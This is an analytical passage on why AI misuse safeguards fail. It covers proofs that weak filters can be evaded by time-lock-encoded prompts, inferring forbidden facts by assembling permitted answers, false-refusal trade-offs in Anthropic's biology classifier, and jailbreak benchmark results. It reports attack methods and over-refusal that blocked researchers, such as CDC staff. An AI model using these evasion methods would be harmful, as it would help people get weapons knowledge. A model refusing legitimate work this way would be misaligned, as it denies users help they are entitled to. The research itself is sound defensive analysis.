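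Most filters use far less computing power than the model they protect, because a filter as large as the model would be slow and expensive. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that an attacker can in principle exploit this gap. The paper shows that, for some models, no filter can tell certain harmful prompts from ordinary ones if it can't see inside the model, has to run significantly faster than the model, and must let ordinary prompts through.

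Their proof relies on a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to make but slow to open, even for someone with many computers working in parallel. In the standard version, the maker picks two large primes *p* and *q*, multiplies them to get *n*, chooses a random number *r*, and sets this as the solution:

*r*^(2^*t*) mod *n*

This is the remainder when *r* is squared *t* times and the result is divided by *n*. Cryptographers believe that anyone who doesn't know the primes has to do the *t* squarings one after another. The maker can take a shortcut by replacing the exponent with its remainder on division by (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1). With the toy numbers *p* = 7, *q* = 11, *r* = 2 and *t* = 10, a solver squares ten times and gets a remainder of 16. The maker divides the exponent, 2¹⁰ or 1,024, by 60, gets a remainder of 4, and calculates 2⁴ = 16.

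The proof then has four steps:

1. The attacker locks a forbidden request in a puzzle that the model has time to open and the filter doesn't.
2. The locked request looks like a string of random digits. Text generators use random digits to choose their words, so the attacker can use these digits to generate a prompt that reads like any other.
3. The model recovers the digits from the wording, opens the puzzle and answers the request.
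4. A filter that recognised the prompt would have told the puzzle from random digits without doing the work, and the assumption rules that out.

The third step needs a model built to behave in this way, and Ball and colleagues concede that theirs is contrived. They answer that a filter designed without access to the model's internals has to work for every model. This is a good argument against a regulator policing an untrusted company's model from outside, but a weaker one against a company filtering a model it knows well. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) overstates the result, because a filter that can't protect every possible model may still protect a particular one.

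The theorem also doesn't settle how much weaker the filter has to be. It covers filters that take fewer than roughly *t*^ε steps, where ε is some number between 0 and 1 that the proof leaves unspecified. Suppose the model takes a trillion steps and the filter takes 1 per cent as many, or 10 billion. The theorem covers this filter if ε is 0.9, which puts the limit at about 63 billion steps, but not if ε is 0.5, which puts it at a million.

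A filter on the model's replies would catch a plain answer, however well the attacker had hidden the question. Ball and colleagues therefore prove a separate theorem about output filters, which holds even if the filter has more time than the model. In this theorem, the reply contains the puzzle and counts as harmful because someone can solve it later. Ball and colleagues grant that output filters are trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise, so the theorem is most relevant to replies whose consequences take a long time to work out and least relevant to an open recipe for a weapon.

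Ordinary models can evidently do some of what the contrived model in the proofs does. The revised version of *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of known jailbreak prompts, disguised so that a model had to do some work to read them. Disguising them raised the share that got past one version of Llama Guard, a small filter made by Meta, from 34 per cent to between 66 and 88 per cent, depending on the disguise. Quanta Magazine reports that related attacks got forbidden information from Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok. Neither result tests a probe like Anthropic's, which reads the main model's activations and so falls outside the theorem.

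### Whether the assumptions survived 2026

The proofs by Wolf and colleagues and by Glukhov and colleagues don't depend on any computation being hard, so no new algorithm can invalidate them. Ball and colleagues assume that time-lock puzzles exist. In their revised paper, they also assume the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that a standard logic problem called 3-SAT needs exponential time, as Lance Fortnow explained in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. None of the three sets of proofs uses that hypothesis. One-way functions can exist without it, because they only have to resist algorithms that run in polynomial time, and many running times fall between polynomial and exponential. An algorithm that took 2^√*n* steps would refute the hypothesis but still need 2¹⁰⁰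 steps when *n* is 10,000. A proof that P equals NP would rule out both one-way functions and time-lock puzzles, but whether P equals NP was still an open question in early December.

The cryptographic findings of December 2026 are harder to assess. *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* announced weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but named no algorithms. The standard puzzle fails if someone can factor *n* quickly or find a shortcut for repeated squaring. Bloomingbit relayed a Financial Times report that the findings don't break RSA-2048, a common system that also depends on factoring being hard. This suggests that factoring is still hard, but doesn't settle whether repeated squaring has a shortcut.

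If repeated squaring failed, there would still be time-lock puzzles based on a lattice problem called Learning With Errors. According to the joint statement, the findings don't affect the newer US post-quantum standards, most of which use related lattice problems. In 2025 Ball and colleagues proved their theorem only for repeated squaring, but the 2026 version states it for any time-lock puzzle, provided one-way functions exist. One-way functions alone may not be enough to build such a puzzle. *Physical Time-Lock Puzzles* (2026) cites a proof that an idealised random function can't provide a puzzle that takes longer to open with parallel computers than to make.

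Ball and colleagues also prove versions of their theorem that need no time-lock puzzle. If the model and the attacker share a secret key, one-way functions are enough, and the result holds even for filters more powerful than the model. But this requires a model that works with the attacker. The theorem about time-lock puzzles still stands, with some doubt about the standard construction of those puzzles. If every such puzzle failed, one proof of the limits of filtering would no longer apply, but developers still wouldn't have a reliable filter.

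### From some jailbreak to a useful one

These theorems show that perfect safeguards are impossible in certain settings. This is a technical difficulty in the strictest sense, because no amount of engineering skill could overcome it. But the attacks that remain possible could still require more resources than almost anyone has.

An extreme case from Glukhov and colleagues shows how large the gap between proof and practice can be. If a censor allows even two different replies, a user could in principle receive a forbidden text one bit at a time, with one reply standing for 0 and the other for 1. A thousand-word answer has about 6,000 characters, or 48,000 bits at eight per character, so the user would need 48,000 exchanges. The developer could notice the pattern during any of them. The proof is correct, but the attack poses little risk to a company that counts messages.

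The theorems also don't show that a jailbreak's output would be useful. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* measured how much performance models lose when jailbroken, using 28 jailbreaks and five sets of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1 per cent of its performance, but the more capable Opus 4.6, at its highest reasoning effort, lost only 7.7 per cent. Performance fell more on tasks that required reasoning than on tasks that required recall. The protection gained when a disguised request confuses the model therefore shrinks as models improve.

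### Assembling a forbidden answer from permitted ones

One more argument by Glukhov and colleagues comes closer to practice, because it needs neither a secret code nor a jailbreak. A complex text *w* consists of parts *e*₁ to *e*ₙ and a structure *S* that joins them:

*w* = *S*(*e*₁, *e*₂, …, *e*ₙ)

A user who knows the structure can request the parts in separate conversations. Each part may be permitted although the whole is not.

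Suppose a company's chatbot answers questions about the budget and may give totals for groups, but must not reveal anyone's salary. A department has ten employees, one of whom joined this year. A colleague asks for the department's total pay and learns that it is £412,000. In a new conversation, the colleague asks for the total pay of everyone in the department who joined before this year and learns that it is £371,000, so the new employee must earn £41,000.

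Better judgment of single answers would not prevent this, because the second total is the same whether or not the person asking has seen the first. A censor that sees only the answer must therefore make the same decision in both cases. Allowing the total lets someone who has the first one learn the salary, while blocking it denies a harmless figure to an accountant who has asked nothing else.

Even if the censor reviewed everything an employee has asked, two colleagues could each ask one question and combine the answers. Somebody who already knows the other nine salaries needs only the first total, so the censor would also have to know what each reader knows. Requests in biology depend on context in the same way.

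Assembling an answer from parts also has limits. It helps only an attacker who lacks the parts but knows how they fit together, which a novice may not know. Glukhov and colleagues point out that the model might supply the overall plan as well, though a request for the plan is more likely to trigger a filter than a request for one part.

### What exactly the rule prohibits

The chatbot never stated anyone's salary, so it would have obeyed a rule that forbids only replies containing a salary, but broken one that forbids letting anyone work out a salary. The company's staff may all agree that salaries are private without having chosen between these rules.

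Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, make the second kind of rule precise by measuring information instead of judging texts. Let *p* be the probability that an attacker assigns to the correct answer to a forbidden question, before and after talking to the model. The leakage is:

*p*(after) × ln(*p*(after) ÷ *p*(before))

A rise from 10 to 90 per cent scores 1.98. A rise from 0.1 to 0.9 per cent is also ninefold but scores only 0.02, because the attacker is still almost certainly wrong. A safeguard can use this score to limit the expected leakage over a whole series of questions. Glukhov and colleagues prove that any such limit also makes the model less useful to honest users, because the same information helps attackers and honest users alike. To protect the new employee, the company has to withhold or blur some of the totals its accountants need.

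Someone therefore has to decide how much leakage is too much, and people who share the aim could set different limits, as with the cut-offs in biology. Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who worked on the time-lock proofs, told Quanta Magazine that even the usual definition of alignment was unclear to her because "human values seem to be a moving target".

This affects premise 3 of the numbered argument, that enforcement keeps failing. When a user assembles a forbidden answer from permitted ones, enforcement has failed only if the rule covers what people can infer. The failure is then partly technical, because a censor that judges each answer separately can't enforce such a rule. Under a looser limit on leakage, however, some of the same cases would be acceptable. Amer and colleagues recommend that, when no guard can enforce a policy without error, the policy should specify which errors are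 tolerated, at what rate and against which adversary.

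## False refusals and the price of a strict safeguard

A model that refused every question about biology would almost never break the ban on weapons help, but it would be useless to biologists. The technical task is therefore to tell harmful requests from legitimate ones without refusing too many of the legitimate ones. Engineers can count those refusals, but deciding how many are acceptable is a value judgement.

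### Moving the threshold and improving the classifier

A classifier scores each request, and the developer blocks everything above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold blocks more harmful requests but also more legitimate ones, and raising it does the opposite. A developer can change the threshold in a minute, without any advance in engineering. Improving the classifier takes better training data or a better design, but it moves the scores of harmful and legitimate requests further apart, so the developer can miss fewer harmful requests and also refuse fewer legitimate ones.

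Suppose, with invented numbers, that the scores of legitimate requests form a bell curve centred on 0 and those of harmful requests form one centred on *d*, each with a standard deviation of 1. If *t* is the threshold and Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*, then:

share of legitimate requests refused = 1 − Φ(*t*)

share of harmful requests missed = Φ(*t* − *d*)

| Change | *d* | *t* | Legitimate requests refused | Harmful requests missed |
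|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 3 | 1 | 15.9% | 2.3% |
| Higher threshold, same classifier | 3 | 2 | 2.3% | 15.9% |
| Higher threshold, better classifier | 4 | 2 | 2.3% | 2.3% |

Raising the threshold alone and using the better classifier both cut false refusals by 86 per cent, and a company could announce either change in the same words. But raising the threshold alone lets through seven times as many harmful requests, while the better classifier lets through no more than before.

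A developer can also reduce refusals by permitting something it used to forbid. This changes which requests count as harmful, so the number of blocks can fall even if the classifier is no more accurate.

### Rare attackers and many honest users

Real attempts to get help with a weapon are presumably so rare that even an accurate safeguard blocks mostly honest people. For illustration, suppose that users have 100 million conversations with a model and that its safeguards wrongly block 0.05 per cent of them, the rate Anthropic measured on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Suppose also that ten conversations are real attempts and that the safeguards catch 95 per cent of such attempts. They then block about 50,000 legitimate conversations and, on average, 9.5 real attempts:

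9.5 ÷ (50,000 + 9.5) ≈ 0.00019

Only about one block in 5,000 is correct. The classifier in this example is still very informative, because a block multiplies the odds that the user is an attacker by 1,900 (0.95 ÷ 0.0005), but those odds started at one in ten million. For half of all blocks to be correct, the false refusal rate would have to fall to about one in ten million.

Many people would accept 5,000 false refusals to stop one attempt at mass murder, particularly if most of the affected users still get an answer from a slightly weaker model. Catching the last few attempts requires many more false refusals per attempt. Suppose a lower threshold raised the share caught from 95 to 99 per cent and doubled the false refusals. The developer would block another 50,000 legitimate conversations to catch 0.4 more attempts on average, or 125,000 for each extra attempt. Two people who would both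 accept 5,000 false refusals to stop one attempt could easily disagree about accepting 125,000.

An average over all users also hides which users are wrongly refused most often. Suppose that biologists and clinicians asking about pathogens or toxins account for 100,000 of the 100 million conversations and 40,000 of the 50,000 false refusals. Their false refusal rate is 40 per cent and everyone else's is about 0.01 per cent, but the published average is still 0.05 per cent.

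Anthropic's launch announcement for Fable 5, as quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, said that more than 95 per cent of sessions involved no switch to a weaker model. That figure covered all subjects, and a biologist who used Fable 5 for work would have met the switch constantly. The burden can also be hard to see in benchmarks. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that on a broad test of scientific research, the public Fable 5.2 scored 74.6 per cent and the less restricted Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3. The gap is small overall, but it comes from tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened, so it matters to a scientist whose work consists of those tasks.

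### The Fable 5 biology classifier

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Dianne Na Penn, an Anthropic senior product manager, said in Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026) that the company was releasing the model then because it felt more confident in its guardrails. The system passed almost every biology question to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 and notified the user.

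This was awkward because Anthropic was also promoting its new models for drug discovery. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* describes a swift backlash from AI researchers when they learned that Fable 5 would send questions about biological and chemical research to an Opus model. HLTH (2026) reported that parts of drug discovery were about ten times faster with Mythos 5, but only selected biology researchers and members of Anthropic's cybersecurity programme could use that version.

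On launch day, Interconnects wrote that examples of the biology and cybersecurity filters firing were already spreading online, and that the filters seemed "quite sensitive". It called them frustrating but accepted that Anthropic was entitled to use them. Anthropic's August account supports the complaint. It lists interpreting laboratory results, understanding symptoms and learning biology among the everyday uses the classifier had been disrupting.

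Anthropic defended the broad classifier by saying that the alternative was to delay the model for weeks or months. Compared with a delay, biologists lost little, because they got the same answer from Opus that they would have got while waiting, and everyone else got Fable 5 sooner. The defence is weaker if Anthropic could have written narrower rules before the launch, since the rewrite took only several weeks once it began.

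Telling users about each diversion probably made a wide margin more necessary, because attackers could learn from the notices which wording the classifier catches. The notices also let honest users know to take the answer less seriously or look elsewhere. Hiding the diversions would deny attackers that information but greatly reduce trust. Interconnects most harshly criticized another safeguard, which was meant to limit Fable 5's help with developing advanced AI models without telling the user. Anthropic soon gave up the secrecy.

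On 7 August Anthropic announced the narrower biology classifier, which cut diversions by about 85 per cent in its tests. The rewritten rules described harmless uses in detail, and experts inside and outside the company had commented on them. Patients and students probably noticed the difference most. Anthropic promised clinicians more help.

Fable 5 continued to pass questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to an Opus model, by then Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology or drug development. This could hinder research like the development of captopril, one of Anthropic's own examples. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating toxic components of snake venom. A chemist who wanted Fable 5's help with a similar project in August would presumably have got Opus 5 instead.

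The 85 per cent is therefore another average, and a poor measure of what changed for the people with the strongest complaint. Suppose that the old classifier diverted 1,000 biology questions a day, 100 of them from professional researchers. If the new one diverts 150, including all 100 from the researchers, diversions have fallen by 94 per cent for everyone else but not at all for the researchers.

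Anthropic said it had verified that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research. The announcement gives no miss rate or attack success rate, so outsiders can't tell whether the change resembles the second or third row of the table above. Anthropic's November comparison of Fable 5.2 with Fable 5.1 doesn't settle this either.

Independent checks would help people outside Anthropic judge whether a classifier's threshold is too loose. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a critique posted on LessWrong, criticizes the company for disclosing no outside assessment of that model's chemical and biological risk, although it had given third parties a similar version to review for other dangers. This criticism concerns what the model can do, but outsiders also need to know how well the classifier guards it.

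Diverting a question to a weaker model also protects the public only if that model can't help much. Anthropic says Opus 5 lacks Fable 5's biological ability, but Opus 5 drafted the poxvirus grant application. As the fallback models improve, sending them suspicious questions will provide less protection.

### Redrawn rules or better detection

Anthropic credits the improvement to the rewritten rules and to a classifier that had become better at "discerning subtle differences" between harmless and dual-use questions, but it doesn't say how much each contributed.

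Much of the 85 per cent probably came from Anthropic changing what it chose to block. At launch, the company deliberately blocked almost all biology. A classifier that diverted a question about a blood test was following its instructions, so the diversion was a false refusal but not a detection error. Anthropic had to change those instructions in August to let the question through. The company's diagram of the update also suggests a change in policy, since it shows the boundary moving across the safety margin.

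But narrower rules are harder to apply, because the classifier must distinguish a nurse's question about an infection from a virologist's question about the same infection, not just recognise that a message concerns biology. If the June classifier couldn't do that reliably, Anthropic could not have adopted the August rules in June without missing more harmful requests. Better detection may therefore have contributed more than its direct share of the 85 per cent, by making the new rules safe enough to use.

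Anthropic could measure the two effects separately. It could sample the questions that the June classifier diverted and the August one allowed, and have experts label each under the June rules. If the June rules forbade 700 questions out of 1,000 and the old classifier had misclassified the other 300, about 70 per cent of the gain would come from the new rules. To check for a hidden change of threshold, Anthropic could set both classifiers to refuse the same share of harmless questions and compare how many harmful ones each missed. The company has been more open about cybersecurity. Its *Made with Fable 5.1* attributes part of a 60 per cent fall in false positives to a decision to permit the discovery of software flaws.

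The reason false refusals fell matters for the claim that the difficulty is purely technical. Those that stopped because Anthropic permitted more had resulted from an earlier decision about risk, while those that stopped because the classifier got better had resulted from a technical limit. A count of diversions can't show how much of the drop came from each cause.

### The hantavirus outbreak

The harm a false refusal does also depends on when it happens. During an outbreak of hantavirus, which is carried by rodents and can be fatal to people, Claude's restrictions reportedly interfered with researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) who were trying to work with information about a pathogen. Digital Trends and Constantin both relayed this in July from an investigation by The Wall Street Journal.

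In a log of refusals, the CDC's blocked questions would count the same as a student's. A student can wait or read a textbook, but an investigator trying to stop an infection from spreading may have neither the time nor a good substitute. A developer that judges a threshold by the number of false refusals will miss this difference. To account for it, the developer would have to weight each refusal by the harm it causes, which is much harder to measure.

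Anthropic could have exempted CDC staff without loosening the rules for strangers, because the CDC is among the easiest legitimate users to identify. The case therefore doesn't show that the threshold was too strict for everyone. A local doctor who sees the first unexplained cases would be harder to exempt in advance.

According to Digital Trends, OpenAI's executives were reluctant to make their models refuse large numbers of biology questions, because public health workers and drug researchers rely on them. Anthropic, by contrast, told The New York Times that it applies strict thresholds to dangerous biology requests even if this blocks some legitimate ones, as relayed in Ynetnews' *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports*. Both companies forbid help with biological weapons. The difference may partly reflect the abilities of their models or the quality of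 their classifiers, and each position may also suit the company commercially. But two developers with identical technology could still make these two choices.

### Vetted access for professionals

Vetted access lets a developer set a looser threshold for people who have proved who they are and why they need the model. Carter and Butchello (2026), in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, also apply the idea to specialised biological software.

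Suppose that, in the bell-curve example above, the original classifier uses a threshold of 1 for the public and 2 for vetted biologists. The vetted biologists' refusals fall from 15.9 to 2.3 per cent. If one harmful request in ten comes from somebody who has passed the vetting, the share of harmful requests missed rises from 2.3 to 3.6 per cent. Loosening the threshold for everyone would have raised it to 15.9 per cent. The benefit shrinks if attackers can easily pass the vetting. If half of harmful requests come from vetted users, the system misses about 9 per cent. An attacker who can pass as a professional biologist may also be more dangerous.

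Anthropic's programme took months to reach most scientists. In late August, *Expanding support for scientists* announced that the company was working with the US government on access to Mythos models for life scientists and had enrolled its first participants. Other researchers in biology and chemistry still had to use Opus models. In the same month, *Claude accelerates protein design* presented results from Mythos and Opus while Anthropic still blocked such research tasks in its most capable model. By November, life scientists could apply for Mythos 5.2 through the Life Sciences Verification Program.

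The loss to people without access to Mythos 5.2 varies by task. In Anthropic's test of designing proteins that bind to a target, Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1 per cent and Opus 5.5 scored 82.6 per cent. Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off, but ordinary customers get it with them on, so a protein designer without Mythos might lose more than this small difference.

OpenAI vets organisations, and OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* sets out what it asks of them. An applicant must have:

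- a verifiable identity, an affiliation and the authority to apply for the organisation;
- a research purpose that fits the institution's mission;
- channels for reporting misconduct, controls against misuse by insiders, and a named person who oversees access.

Approved uses can include vaccine development, public health work and supervised teaching. The customer must report any suspected misuse within 24 hours. It must also pay OpenAI's costs if a third party brings a successful claim over use that broke the terms, unless the customer is a government body that can't legally agree to this. OpenAI offers its most capable biology model, GPT-Rosalind, through a separate application.

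Organisations that already watch for misuse can catch some of what an identity check misses, such as a stolen account. But the same conditions favour large institutions such as universities and drug companies, which have lawyers and compliance staff. A three-person start-up may have no one to run an insider-threat programme and may be unable to accept the liability, and an independent researcher has no organisation to verify.

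OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the company's standard safeguards can create "high friction for some researchers", but it offers relief only to select institutions that have service agreements with the company. Some scientists who qualify may still decide not to apply. For example, Mythos 5.2 comes with 30 days of data retention by default, which a company with an unpatented drug may be unwilling to accept.

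Vetting therefore also wrongly excludes some people, and these errors are harder to count than a classifier's. The developer can review blocked questions and rejected applications, but has no record of a biologist at a small laboratory who reads the conditions and never applies. The published false refusal rate may therefore fall while that biologist still can't use the model for work.

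## How much of the failure is due to lack of effort

Outsiders can't easily check premise 2 of the numbered argument, that developers seriously try to enforce the ban, because companies rarely publish what they spend on safeguards. Test results offer an indirect check. If attacks work on one company's model but fail on a competitor's, a working defence exists and the first company hasn't used it.

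### FAR.AI's comparison of four models

FAR.AI, a research non-profit in California, ran such a comparison in the summer of 2026. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5. They collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from papers, code repositories and online forums, which an attacker can combine in more than 100 million ways. A computer picked 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red teamer chose another 500.

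The team tested each combination separately in five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks. A combination had to pass three rounds in a domain to count as a universal jailbreak there:

1. It had to work on at least half of 8 harmful requests.
2. It had to work on at least half of 24 new ones.
3. It had to work on at least 75 per cent of the domain's full set of 72.

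Half the requests stated a harmful aim openly. The other half asked for technical details with little or no legitimate use, and two outside experts reviewed each of those. When the team asked the four models whether each request was harmful, the models labelled it harmful or refused to process it in all but one of 1,440 cases. The experts agreed less on requests about chemistry and explosives, but an unclear rule can't explain much of the difference between the models.

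| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by an expert | Estimated cost of finding one, chemical | Estimated cost of finding one, biological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $102 | above $14,200 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $307 | above $14,200 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | above $14,200 | above $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | above $14,200 | above $14,200 |

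On Grok 4.5, 77 per cent of the expert's combinations were universal in at least one domain. FAR.AI's best-known figures are what it spent on the random search per universal jailbreak found, about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The random search found no universal jailbreak for biology on any of the four models, so neither figure is the cost of getting help with a biological weapon. FAR.AI's launch announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), says the $58 attack on Grok drew out harmful information "across every domain we tested", but the full report's results for biology don't support that, at least for universal jailbreaks.

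### What the $14,200 bound means

Dividing by the number of jailbreaks found is impossible when the number is zero, so Timm and colleagues estimated a lower bound from a model of how an attacker would search. Their attacker tries combinations in random order, gives each a quick trial on 8 requests, and runs a longer trial of about 100 requests only on those that pass. Apart from a correction for near-duplicates, the expected cost is:

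price per request × requests per combination × combinations tried before one works

The last factor is unknown for a model that withstood everything, but the failed attempts limit how small it can be. If a share *r* of all combinations works, the chance that 1,000 random ones all fail is:

(1 − *r*)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ e^(−1000*r*)

This chance is 5 per cent when *r* is about 0.3 per cent. So, with 95 per cent confidence, at most about 3 combinations in 1,000 work, and an attacker would have to try at least 333 on average. Multiplying 333 by the cost of testing each combination gives the bound.

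The launch announcement compares $58 with $14,000, but these numbers come from different calculations. The gap is still very large when the same cost model is used for all four models. Grok 4.5 then costs $102 to $206 to break in the four domains other than biology, and Gemini 3.1 Pro costs $307 to $581. Claude and GPT are at least 69 to 139 times as expensive to break as Grok in those domains, and at least 24 to 46 times as expensive as Gemini.

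The bound applies only to this toolkit. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses because running them at this scale would have cost too much. One such attack, described earlier, defeated Anthropic's classifiers for about $330 in queries, though it used accounts exempt from bans.

Grading errors also weaken the results for biology. Software graded the answers, and the team checked 600 of its grades against human labels. The software wrongly counted 2.3 per cent of failed attacks as successes, but it missed 23.6 per cent of successful attacks overall and a third of those in biology. At that rate, a jailbreak that worked on every biology request would score about 67 per cent on average, below the 75 per cent threshold. The software can still detect biology jailbreaks, since ten of the expert's combinations passed the threshold for biology on the older Grok 4.3,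 but its errors make finding none weaker evidence of safety than it looks.

Comparisons between models are more reliable. The software missed about the same share of successes on Gemini 3.1 Pro as on Grok 4.3, so its errors can't explain why hundreds of attacks worked on two models and none on the others. The team didn't check whether the answers were scientifically accurate.

### Known attacks and new ones

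FAR.AI used the same techniques to define a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. A model meets it if no known or easily found version of these jailbreaks reliably gets usable help with weapons or cyberattacks. Developers can meet it with defences their competitors already use and have described publicly. FAR.AI accepts that a model can meet the standard and still be insecure, but argues that one that fails has weaknesses its developer could have fixed. The launch announcement concludes that security today is "a choice, not a limit of technology".

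The best evidence that lack of effort explains some of the failure is that a single company protects some subjects far more than others. When Timm and colleagues sent their requests to Gemini without any jailbreak, Google's filters stopped 97 to 100 per cent of the biology requests before they reached the model, but none of the requests about nuclear and radiological weapons, explosives or hacking. Google could evidently build a filter, and as one of the world's richest companies it could presumably have afforded more.

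xAI's record is similar. The expert's combinations included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but just as many or more in each of the other four domains. So xAI substantially improved its protection for biology without doing the same elsewhere.

According to xAI's *Biosecurity at the frontier* (2026), Grok 4.6 improved again in September. On a test by the outside evaluator LatchBio, it refused 59.2 per cent of tasks that hid a biological hazard inside ordinary-looking research and completed 64.8 per cent of routine ones. No other model tested exceeded 50 per cent on both. LatchBio found that nearly all the refusals came from the model's own reasoning rather than separate filters. But the model still failed to refuse about two in five of the hazardous tasks, so disguised requests remain difficult even for a company that is visibly trying to stop them.

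In *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, FAR.AI's chief executive Adam Gleave suggests that weak safeguards are not entirely a matter of choice. He says developers began by building safeguards for biology partly because their voluntary commitments focused on it. He adds that a good safeguard takes about a year of repeated testing and repair, so a company that decided today to match Anthropic would stay vulnerable for some time. Gleave also thinks the line between safe and dangerous requests is clearer in biology than in chemistry, where much of the sensitive knowledge concerns ordinary manufacturing.

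The cost of a wide safety margin also differs by subject. Anthropic can afford one in biology, where Fable 5 passed even Gleave's question about how sake ferments to a weaker model. Gleave argues that the same approach can't work for hacking, because writing malicious software closely resembles ordinary programming, and AI companies make their money from coding. The gaps outside biology may therefore reflect a commercial choice as well as low effort.

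The main reply to FAR.AI is that a model that withstands known attacks may not withstand new ones. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) describes tests of 15 hosted models from five companies. Single prompts succeeded against Claude models only a few per cent of the time, but attacks in which the attacker could adapt over several turns succeeded 11 to 16 per cent of the time. The multi-turn rate was nearly 25 per cent for GPT-5.4, 73 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro and 88 per cent for Grok 4.1 Fast. These models were older than the ones FAR.AI ranked, but the order was much the same, and no developer's multi-turn rate was near zero.

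Turning on Grok's reasoning mode roughly halved its 88 per cent figure. xAI had therefore already built a feature that made the model much harder to attack, but left it off by default, presumably because reasoning takes time and computing power.

More recent figures also show that every developer still has failures. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, gives the chance that a single attempt gets past a model's biology safeguards. Among models released in November 2026, the chance was 2.9 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. At that rate, 24 independent attempts against GPT-6.2 Astra would give an even chance of at least one success, though one success isn't a universal jailbreak.

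FAR.AI is therefore right about the failures it found on Grok and Gemini, because other companies had already shown how to prevent them. The failures that remain on the best-defended models are better evidence of a technical limit. Gleave estimates that a determined expert needs weeks to break OpenAI's or Anthropic's safeguards. After a decade of doubting that anyone would solve the problem, he now thinks defenders can have the advantage against detailed, multi-turn requests for harmful help, because an attacker has to keep the model complying over thousands of words without triggering any monitor. This is one expert's judgement, but it goes against what he had argued for most of his career.

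### Whether robustness follows investment

The UK AI Security Institute also attributes the differences between developers mostly to effort. In its latest tests, basic, widely available jailbreaks worked on some recent systems, while others took specialists many hours to jailbreak. It says this usually depends on how much a company has put into building and testing defences, and on which systems it chooses to protect with the most advanced ones.

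The Institute tested whether some models resist attacks better simply because they are more capable. It compared models' scores on a hard science test with how often attacks from a public competition succeeded against them. The correlation was very weak (R² = 0.097), so differences in capability accounted for only about 10 per cent of the variation in robustness. Greater capability can even help an attacker if the model understands a disguised request that a weaker monitor misses.

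The low correlation rules out the idea that the problem will disappear as models improve, but it doesn't show that money makes the difference. The Institute bases that claim on its experience working with the companies, which is good evidence but doesn't measure spending. Companies that invest more may also have more skilled security staff or start earlier.

The companies' disclosures support the same conclusion. The forum post *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* compared how four developers documented their protection against biological misuse. OpenAI and especially Anthropic had published a reasonable plan and decent evidence that it worked. Google DeepMind had disclosed almost nothing about its safeguards, and xAI said it used "filters" without explaining what they were. OpenAI and Anthropic, which had explained their safeguards best, later withstood FAR.AI's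 attacks. Four companies are too few to prove that better disclosure goes with stronger safeguards, but a developer that has tested its safeguards thoroughly has more to publish.

Developers also differ in how they respond when outsiders find a weakness. According to Gleave, in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, developers dispute how severe a reported jailbreak is, set their own timetable for repairs and don't promise to act. He said on the podcast that one developer told FAR.AI that a universal jailbreak it considered severe was "not on our roadmap", while another treated the same kind of result as its highest priority. Both companies presumably oppose biological weapons, but they disagree about how urgently to repair a safeguard.

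Investment doesn't prevent every lapse, either. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that an early version of the model, with its classifiers switched off, rarely refused requests for help evading the screening of DNA orders, though earlier OpenAI models had refused them. SecureBio reported this on 30 October, and the updated versions it received on 6 November refused every request on the test. Versions with the full safeguards had refused throughout, so the other safeguards covered the gap. OpenAI clearly knew how to train the refusal, since it restored it within about a week, but it took an outside test to reveal that the refusal was missing.

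Even the strongest developers have options they haven't fully used. Gleave considers account bans weak because resellers make new accounts cheap, and suggests that companies require a minimum deposit to make each new account more expensive without demanding identification. In the earlier model of attempts and bans, an attacker needed 35 accounts for an even chance of success, which would cost $7,000 at a hypothetical $200 each. A deposit would also deter some students and researchers, so a company might have reasons other than neglect for not requiring one.

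### Open-weight models

A developer that releases a model's weights gives up most of these options. Davies says in *State of Jailbreaks* that open-weight models are about 15 times easier to compromise than hosted ones. Gleave says that FAR.AI tests every leading open-weight release and has never needed more than a few hours to break one.

*Security Stress Test* (2026), FAR.AI's study of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reports that attackers with little skill succeeded 98 to 100 per cent of the time in every high-risk domain tested, including biological weapons. A public jailbreak for the previous DeepSeek model still worked unchanged. The operator of the model's online service could have blocked this known attack there, so open weights don't excuse the failure.

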